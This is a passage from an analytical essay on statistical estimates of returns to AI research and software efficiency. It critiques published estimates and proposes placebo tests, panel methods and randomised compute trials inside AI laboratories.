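| Linear programming | 3.2 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 12.6 | 1.51 |

We can learn this much about r from one number because the model supplies most of the information. If the Jones law holds and research input has grown for a long time, the ratio of growth rates must be close to r, so the update moves the estimate towards that ratio. The more often efficiency has doubled, the less the starting point matters and the narrower the range becomes. Linear programming has the fewest doublings, and its median stays nearest to the prior median of 1.

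Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which both series typically grow exponentially, and they admit that this choice matters. When efficiency grew much more slowly than the prior implied, updating on the data tends to attribute part of the shortfall to a low r.

Because the prior excludes λ = 0, none of this tests the law. If someone mistakenly loaded the author counts for a different subject that had grown along the same path as computer vision, the range for r would still be 0.82 to 2.42, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

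The update also treats the growth figure as exact, because the noise in the model represents only luck in research, not errors in measuring efficiency. Some of the figures are very rough. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Author counts for SAT solvers and linear programming grew at almost the same rate, about 8 and 7 per cent a year, so the much higher r for SAT solvers comes almost entirely from that remark. With a four-year doubling time, the ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.1.

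In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models. They counted papers tagged with both natural language processing and deep learning, and again had a single average rate for efficiency. Their central estimate of r is higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, and its 90 per cent range lies above 1.

Ho and Whitfill do not present this as evidence for accelerating progress, though it may seem to be. They point out that papers on language models leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and that the assumption of a constant rate of software progress has weak support. They also consider earlier estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic.

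Ho and Whitfill's alternative measure of input, which combines OpenAI's staff and compute, gives the r of 0.96 calculated earlier. Replacing a count of papers with this measure therefore moves the central estimate for language models from well above the threshold of 1 to just below it. They also calculate that if compute for experiments is a bottleneck too, with a weight of two-thirds, all their estimates fall below 1, including those from paper counts.

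Uncertainty about efficiency could make the paper-count range much wider. The 95 per cent interval for the doubling time of language-model efficiency is 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range of growth rates. Since r is nearly proportional to the growth rate, this uncertainty alone gives a roughly threefold range for r, as wide as the entire published range for computer vision.

### How the estimates become a default

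Other models reuse figures like these, usually without their ranges. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation might affect the world economy, cites Erdil and colleagues for returns "on the order of 1.25" in software, with computer vision and chess as examples. Their central estimate for chess is 0.825 and the others range from 1.08 to 3.54, but none is 1.25.

The simulation needs separate values for λ and β. It takes a λ of about 0.4 from Stockfish, where the data were best, and divides it by 1.25, an r that summarises several fields, to get a β of 0.32. These defaults therefore don't describe any field that anyone has measured. Erdil and colleagues estimated a β of 0.476 for Stockfish. Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 20 per cent under the default β, but would slow it by 28 per cent under Stockfish's.

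*GATE* measures research input as spending. Because spending more does not buy proportionally more research, the default λ is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. Doubling the research budget then makes software progress about 10 per cent faster, compared with 32 per cent for doubling the number of researchers. Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 gives returns to spending of 0.44. Quoting 1.25 as the model's assumption would therefore put it on the wrong side of the threshold, at least when research input is measured in dollars.

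Users can change these values, and the suggested range for β, 0.1 to 1, is suitably wide. But the suggested values for λ are all positive, so they don't include the no-effect baseline.

Cunningham and colleagues also calibrate their model with existing estimates. They conclude that feedback loops are not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. But by using an r of 1 in their calculation, they also assume that research drives efficiency.

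### Simulating the baseline with ten observations

Even if someone assembled ten separate annual readings of AI efficiency, the standard p-values would be unreliable. A researcher could instead simulate the no-effect baseline and see what results it produces.

1. Choose the regression and the statistic in advance, for example the t-statistic on research input in a regression that includes a time trend.
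2. Generate a large number of artificial pairs of series, say 10,000, each with ten values. Give the two series the growth rates and noise of the real ones, but generate each without reference to the other.
3. Put the artificial data through whatever happened to the real data. If analysts kept only record-setting models or filled gaps by interpolation, do the same.
4. Run the same regression on every pair.
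5. Count how many artificial t-statistics are at least as large as the real one, ignoring sign. If 230 of 10,000 are, the p-value is about 0.023.

Ten observations are too few to estimate φ reliably, so the researcher should repeat the simulation for several values, including φ = 1 (a random walk with drift), and report the largest p-value. If the real series may contain a break, as AI capability probably does in 2024, some of the artificial series should too, because two unrelated series that bend in the same year can look closely connected.

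The choice of statistic matters more than the number of simulations. In the earlier ten-observation example, unrelated series usually gave a t-statistic between 12 and 30 in the levels regression, so a t-statistic of 20 from real data would be unremarkable. The table gives rough calculations for a regression that includes a time trend.

| Noise in both series | Unrelated pairs beyond the usual threshold of 2.4 | t-statistic needed to keep false findings to 5% |
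|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 2.4 |
| φ = 0.6 | about 9% | about 2.9 |
| Random walks with drift | about 13% | about 3.4 |

The correction is moderate because ten detrended points leave little room for wandering. It would be larger in a longer record.

The same procedure would improve the two tests by Erdil and colleagues. For US productivity, one would simulate histories from the fitted model with λ = 0, refit both versions to each history, and count how often freeing λ gains 1.1 nats or more. For Stockfish, one could add persistence to the simulated changes and find how much is needed to make a gain of 4.1 nats common.

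Even this much testing is impossible with the published series for machine learning. The yearly values for computer vision are interpolated, so step 3 turns every artificial efficiency series into a straight line as well. A time trend then leaves no variation for research input to explain.

### Placebo inputs

Simulated series are certain to be unrelated to AI efficiency, but a person has to guess how they behave. A placebo input is a real series that grew over the same years and could not have driven AI efficiency, such as the number of authors in a fast-growing branch of medicine. Using one avoids that guess, although it is less certain to be unrelated. The open catalogue that supplied the counts for computer vision could supply dozens of placebos.

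The researcher runs the same regression with each placebo in place of research input and ranks the results by fit. With 19 placebos, the real input would come first by luck one time in twenty, provided the placebos resemble it in growth and persistence. They need to match on growth because a slower-growing placebo gives a steeper slope. In a levels regression, a medical field growing at 0.3 a year would give an apparent r of 3.7 for AI, compared with 1.29 for research input growing at 0.85.

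Twenty real placebo series are not independent, because the same pandemic and the same changes in interest rates affected them all. A few of them may therefore fit the efficiency data well at the same time. These shared shocks also give real series an advantage over simulated ones. If a general investment boom raised both research and efficiency, some placebos will have risen with it, and the research input has to fit better than they do.

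Future research input is also a useful placebo, since next year's hiring cannot cause this year's progress. If next year's input helps predict this year's progress even when the regression includes this year's input, progress is probably leading to more research. Stockfish has daily data on testing, so one could try this at intervals of weeks. A positive result would support the endogeneity worry, but a negative one would not rule it out, because developers might respond to progress within days.

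### What a pass would mean

If the real statistic beats nearly all the simulated ones, that is evidence against independent trends with the assumed persistence. If it also beats the placebos, a general boom becomes a less likely explanation. Neither result rules out a cause specific to AI, such as a breakthrough that both draws in researchers and raises efficiency. Passing these tests also does not show how large λ is, or whether the law would still hold if research input grew a hundredfold in a year.

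Passing the test is stronger evidence of an effect if a real effect would pass more often. In the ten-observation example, measurement noise of 0.5 in log A gives a standard error of 0.94 once the regression includes a time trend. If the true slope were 1, the t-statistic would exceed the passing threshold of 2.9 about one time in ten, compared with one time in twenty for unrelated series. A reader who began 70 per cent confident that research drives efficiency should therefore move to about 82 per cent after a pass and 69 per cent after a failure.

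Better measurement would make the same ten years of data much more informative. With noise of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.19 and a true slope of 1 would pass the test about 97 per cent of the time. The same reader would then be 98 per cent confident of an effect after a pass and about 6 per cent confident after a failure.

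## Looking for variation other than the shared trend

Placebos and simulated baselines help a researcher judge how impressive a fit between two rising series is, but they can't show what happens when research input departs from its trend. For that, the researcher needs data on firms whose research grew at different rates, or an experiment in which someone changes the input on purpose.

### What a comparison of firms can reveal

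A panel follows several units, such as firms, over the same years. The usual panel regression gives every firm its own constant (a firm effect) and every year its own constant (a year effect):

log A = firm effect + year effect + r × log I + error

Here A and I are measured for each firm in each year. Firm effects absorb lasting differences between firms, such as one laboratory starting out ahead. Year effects absorb whatever moved all firms equally in a given year, including the shared trend. The slope then depends on whether firms that expanded their research faster than their rivals also gained efficiency faster.

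With two firms, including year effects is equivalent to regressing the difference in log A between the firms on the difference in log I. Suppose log I grows by 0.9 a year in one firm and 0.7 in the other. Over ten years, year effects remove more than 98 per cent of the variation in log I. If each firm's log A has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the slope is 0.39, about five times that of the levels regression in the ten-observation example.

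The remaining difference between the two firms also has a trend, because one firm's input grows by 0.2 a year more than the other's. If its efficiency also grows by 0.24 a year more for an unrelated reason, such as better training data, the slope is 1.2, which is again only a ratio of two growth rates. The twenty firm-years have been reduced to a single series of ten differences. Giving each firm its own trend would remove this risk, but it would also remove most of the remaining variation. With forty firms, the unrelated causes would tend to average out, but there are only a handful of frontier laboratories.

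Year effects also remove gains that firms get from each other's research, which belong in r. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in a firm's own research eventually raises its efficiency by 0.9 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in its rival's research adds 0.3 per cent. If both firms expand together, r is 1.2. The panel regression would give 0.6, the difference between the two effects, because it measures only the lead that a firm gains over its rival. A panel estimate below 1 can therefore be consistent with an r above 1.

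### Compute and labour at four firms

The efficiency series behind the published estimates of r describe whole fields, so they can't serve as the dependent variable in this regression. The closest existing work is by Whitfill and Wu, who use a 2014–2024 panel of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour.

If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, progress could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for acceleration is r > 1, the same as without a compute bottleneck.

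Whitfill and Wu assume that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a firm should buy more compute per employee, and the size of its response gives the elasticity:

log (research compute per employee) = firm effect + elasticity × log (wage / price of compute) + error

A 10 per cent rise in relative wages leads to 28 per cent more compute per employee if the elasticity is 2.58, and to no change if it is zero.

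Their second version allows for experiments that need more compute as frontier models grow. It measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments that compute would be enough for, which adds the logarithm of frontier training compute to the regression. In the table of results, the first standard error in each bracket allows for correlated errors within a firm, and the second also allows for guesswork in the data.

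| Sample or method | Firm-years | Baseline | With frontier training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.68) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.30) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
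| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Compute and labour replace each other easily in the baseline, but hardly at all in the second version. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is well within the error of zero. The baseline result is also sensitive to the choice of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the estimates with different prices as qualitatively similar, but one of them is 0.89, which is below 1, while the baseline estimate is 2.58.

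Every regression in the August 2025 version of the paper includes firm effects, but none includes year effects, so the shared trend is still in the data. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper while wages changed much less, and compute per employee rose. The baseline estimate is therefore largely the ratio of two growth rates, like the simple estimate of r. DeepMind's 11 annual observations give nearly the same results as the whole panel, which suggests that the comparison between firms contributes very little.

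Adding year effects would leave little variation for estimation. The baseline would then have 15 unknowns for 27 observations. The firms rent similar chips at similar prices, so most of the remaining variation would come from wages, and the wage figures for firms other than DeepMind involve a lot of guesswork. Before 2020, only two firms can be compared, because Anthropic and DeepSeek did not yet exist.

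The second version has a further problem because Whitfill and Wu lack yearly figures for research compute and set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year. The left-hand side of the regression is then log training compute minus log headcount, plus a constant. Log training compute is also on the right-hand side, which partly guarantees a good fit. The estimated elasticity depends only on whether headcount moves with relative wages once training compute is held fixed. An estimate near zero could mean that a laboratory can't replace compute with people. It could equally mean that the regression attributed the other variables' trends to training compute, which has the steepest trend in the data.

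The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute in 2024 as its final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's method implies research compute worth roughly $30 million for OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, when the company spent about $1 billion in 2024 alone. The firm effects absorb a constant error of this kind, but if the share of compute going to experiments rose steadily over the decade, the error also has a trend and biases the slope.

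Another objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the effective price of research compute fell faster than the rental price of chips. If relative wages rose by 0.30 a year and compute per employee by 0.77, both in natural logs, the elasticity is about 2.6. If efficiency also grew by 1.04 a year (a doubling every eight months), adding that to both figures lowers the elasticity to 1.81/1.34, or about 1.35. The correction cancels out in the second version if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training at the same rate.

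The assumption that firms buy the cheapest mix at market prices is also questionable. Some compute comes through partnerships with investors, much of the pay is equity, and a laboratory that doubles its staff every year may find it harder to train new people than to pay them. Wages and compute use may also rise together because researchers have become more productive. To address this, Whitfill and Wu use local wages for skilled labour as an instrument, a variable that should affect a firm's mix only by changing relative prices. The results barely change. But local wages rose over the same years, and an AI boom could raise both local wages and a laboratory's compute use. The instrument is also fairly weak in the second version, with a first-stage F-statistic of 9.9, just under the customary minimum of 10.

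Adding training compute changed the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. If the baseline were right, the estimate should hardly have changed, which is an argument for preferring the second version. But if both versions are wrong, adding a variable can make the bias worse.

Whitfill and Wu urge caution because of the poor data on wages and research compute, the small sample and the assumed form of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the findings for the possibility that experimental compute is a bottleneck, but leaves that bottleneck out of its own model. This seems the right way to use the result for now.

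### Standard errors with four firms

Adding more firms and year effects would not remove serial correlation. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) showed this in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, using women's wages in 50 US states from 1979 to 1999. They picked 25 states and a starting year at random, and pretended that a law had taken effect in those states from that year. By the usual test, the made-up laws had a significant "effect" on wages up to 45 per cent of the time, even though the regression included state and year effects.

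An imaginary law stays in force once passed, so the explanatory variable is very persistent, as are the errors in wages. When Bertrand and colleagues switched the laws on and off at random, the rate of false findings fell to 5 per cent. In one set of simulations, cutting the number of states from 50 to 6 lowered the rate only from 49 to 38 per cent. Shortening the record helped more, but the rate was still 20 per cent with 11 years of data. Estimating φ and correcting for it left the rate at 24 per cent with the full 21 years, partly because short records bias the estimate of φ downward.

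Clustering by firm does not require estimating φ. For each firm, the researcher subtracts the firm's average from the explanatory variable, multiplies each year's result by that year's residual, and adds up the products. The researcher then squares each firm's total, adds the squares across firms, and uses the sum to estimate the variance of the slope. If a firm's errors persist, they accumulate in its total, so the standard error grows as it should.

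Clustering works well with 50 states because the variance is estimated from 50 totals, one per state. With four firms there are only four totals, and the regression forces them to sum to zero, so only three can vary freely. The resulting standard error is erratic and usually too small. Clustering also assumes that firms' errors are independent of each other, which is doubtful when the firms buy the same chips and hire from each other.

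In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) tested a range of remedies with as few as five clusters. The simplest is to raise the threshold for significance. Some software bases the threshold on the number of clusters minus one, which raises it from the usual 1.96 to 3.18 for four firms. Cameron and colleagues found that using the number of clusters minus two, which gives 4.30 for four firms, works better than the usual threshold.

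Applying these thresholds to the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two standard errors gives rough intervals. With 3.18, the interval is 0.4 to 4.7 for the baseline and −1.1 to 0.9 for the second version. With 4.30, both intervals include 1, so neither version shows whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements.

Cameron and colleagues got better results from the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by flipping the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together, with a probability of one half. On the wage data it kept false findings near 5 per cent even with six states. With four firms there are only 16 combinations of signs. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the t-statistic unchanged, so at least 2 of the 16 datasets must match the real result. The smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, so the test can never find an effect at the 5 per cent level.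 *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* gives conditions under which a version of the test is valid with few clusters, but the theory relies on many observations in each, and DeepMind has 11 and the newer firms fewer.

Bertrand and colleagues report that another method works at any sample size. It compares the estimated effect of the real law with the estimates for many imaginary laws. The method is exact if which states passed the real law, and when, was random. AI laboratories' budgets were not assigned at random, but a laboratory could randomly assign budgets to its own teams.

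### Varying research input on purpose

Ho and Whitfill suggested giving teams of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each team makes. The teams would work during the same months with the same tools, so a shared trend could not cause differences in their progress.

For example, a laboratory could give half of its teams twice the usual compute and the other half half the usual amount, which would raise total spending by 25 per cent. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in a team's compute speeds up its progress by 0.5 per cent, and that the logarithm of progress otherwise varies between teams with a standard deviation of 1. Under these assumptions, about 65 teams in total would give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. A large laboratory could run an experiment of this size, whereas separating λ from β with annual data could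 take a century.

Such a trial would measure λ multiplied by the weight of compute in research input, so it would test the no-effect baseline directly. It could not measure β, because ideas get harder to find only as efficiency rises, and a trial of a few months would barely raise efficiency. But β could be calculated from the trial's estimate of λ and an estimate of r from past growth rates. If λ were 0.5 and r were 1, β would also be 0.5.

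The effect on one team may differ from the effect on a whole field. If every team doubled its experiments, more experiments would be duplicates, so λ for the field is probably lower than the estimate from a trial. But if the teams with small budgets used discoveries made by the others, the difference between the groups would be smaller than the true effect.

Varying staff and compute separately would also provide evidence on the elasticity of substitution between them. The table shows how much total research input rises when staff increases but compute doesn't, assuming both start with equal weight.

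| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08x | 1.08x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.16x |
| 2.58 | 1.47x | 4.61x |

Doubling the staff would be enough to detect a severe compute bottleneck, but it would hardly distinguish an elasticity of 1 from Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate. The effects of those two elasticities differ greatly only when labour grows many times faster than compute, as it would if AI systems took over research.

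These trials are still only plans. Whitfill and Wu announced in 2025 that they intended to run randomised trials, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside frontier laboratories as future work. They describe randomising staff and compute as expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still, but the answers would be guesses. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate.

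Ho and Whitfill wanted scaling experiments to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have since run some of these experiments on language models. They found that the Transformer saves far more compute in larger runs, so researchers who test a discovery on small models could seriously misjudge its value.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. A better algorithm then helps only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, however good the research was.

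They also suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to ever larger runs because compute kept growing. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have found different ones. Retraining known algorithms at several sizes can't settle this, because it tests only the algorithms researchers did find. The algorithms found by teams with a fixed compute budget would be better evidence.

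With any of these designs, testing at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill concede this and don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Another option is to study specific barriers to automating research, such as how many examples AI systems need to learn a task. That would help show whether AI systems can replace researchers, but not whether more researchers would bring faster progress.

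### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues also list data that laboratories could release. They consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending is split between the inputs, and how much AI models contribute to research. The table lists the requested data most relevant to r and shows whether each item would add variation beyond the shared trend.

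| Requested data | What it would help measure | New variation in research input |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of efficiency | None, but less measurement error |
| Staff by seniority and role | Growth of research labour | Little, another rising series |
| Total research spending, with a suitable price index | Growth of research input | Little, another rising series |
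| Experimental compute by research area and date | Growth and weight of compute | Some, if areas expanded at different times |
| Compute for AI research assistants by area and date | Growth of AI labour | Some, because it recently left its trend |
| Efficiency at several training scales | How far gains depend on scale | None, but separates research from scaling |
| Results with randomised staff and compute | Substitution between inputs | Independent by design |
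| A randomised trial of more capable models | Effect of AI capability on research | Independent by design |

The first three items would still be worth having, because they would reduce the uncertainty in g_A and g_I.

Figures by research area are the most useful observational data. A large laboratory may have dozens of areas, enough for year effects and clustering to work properly. But managers probably move compute to areas that look promising, which would make the compute seem more productive than it is. Extra testing in promising months could have the same effect for Stockfish. Outsiders could avoid this bias if the data included an unplanned interruption, such as a data centre that opened late and delayed some projects but not others.

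Compute for AI research assistants clearly broke from its trend when OpenAI's share grew 100-fold in six months. But this is only one event, and the models also improved over the same months. Figures for several laboratories, with jumps on different dates, would be more useful.

A trial of more capable models would help estimate the term that Cunningham and colleagues find hardest to measure. In their calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the recent figure at about 9 per cent, even taking the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic at face value, and conclude that progress is below the threshold. That conclusion depends on their assumption that r is 1. The OpenAI calculation gives an r of 2 if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about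 8 per cent and put the 9 per cent estimate above it.
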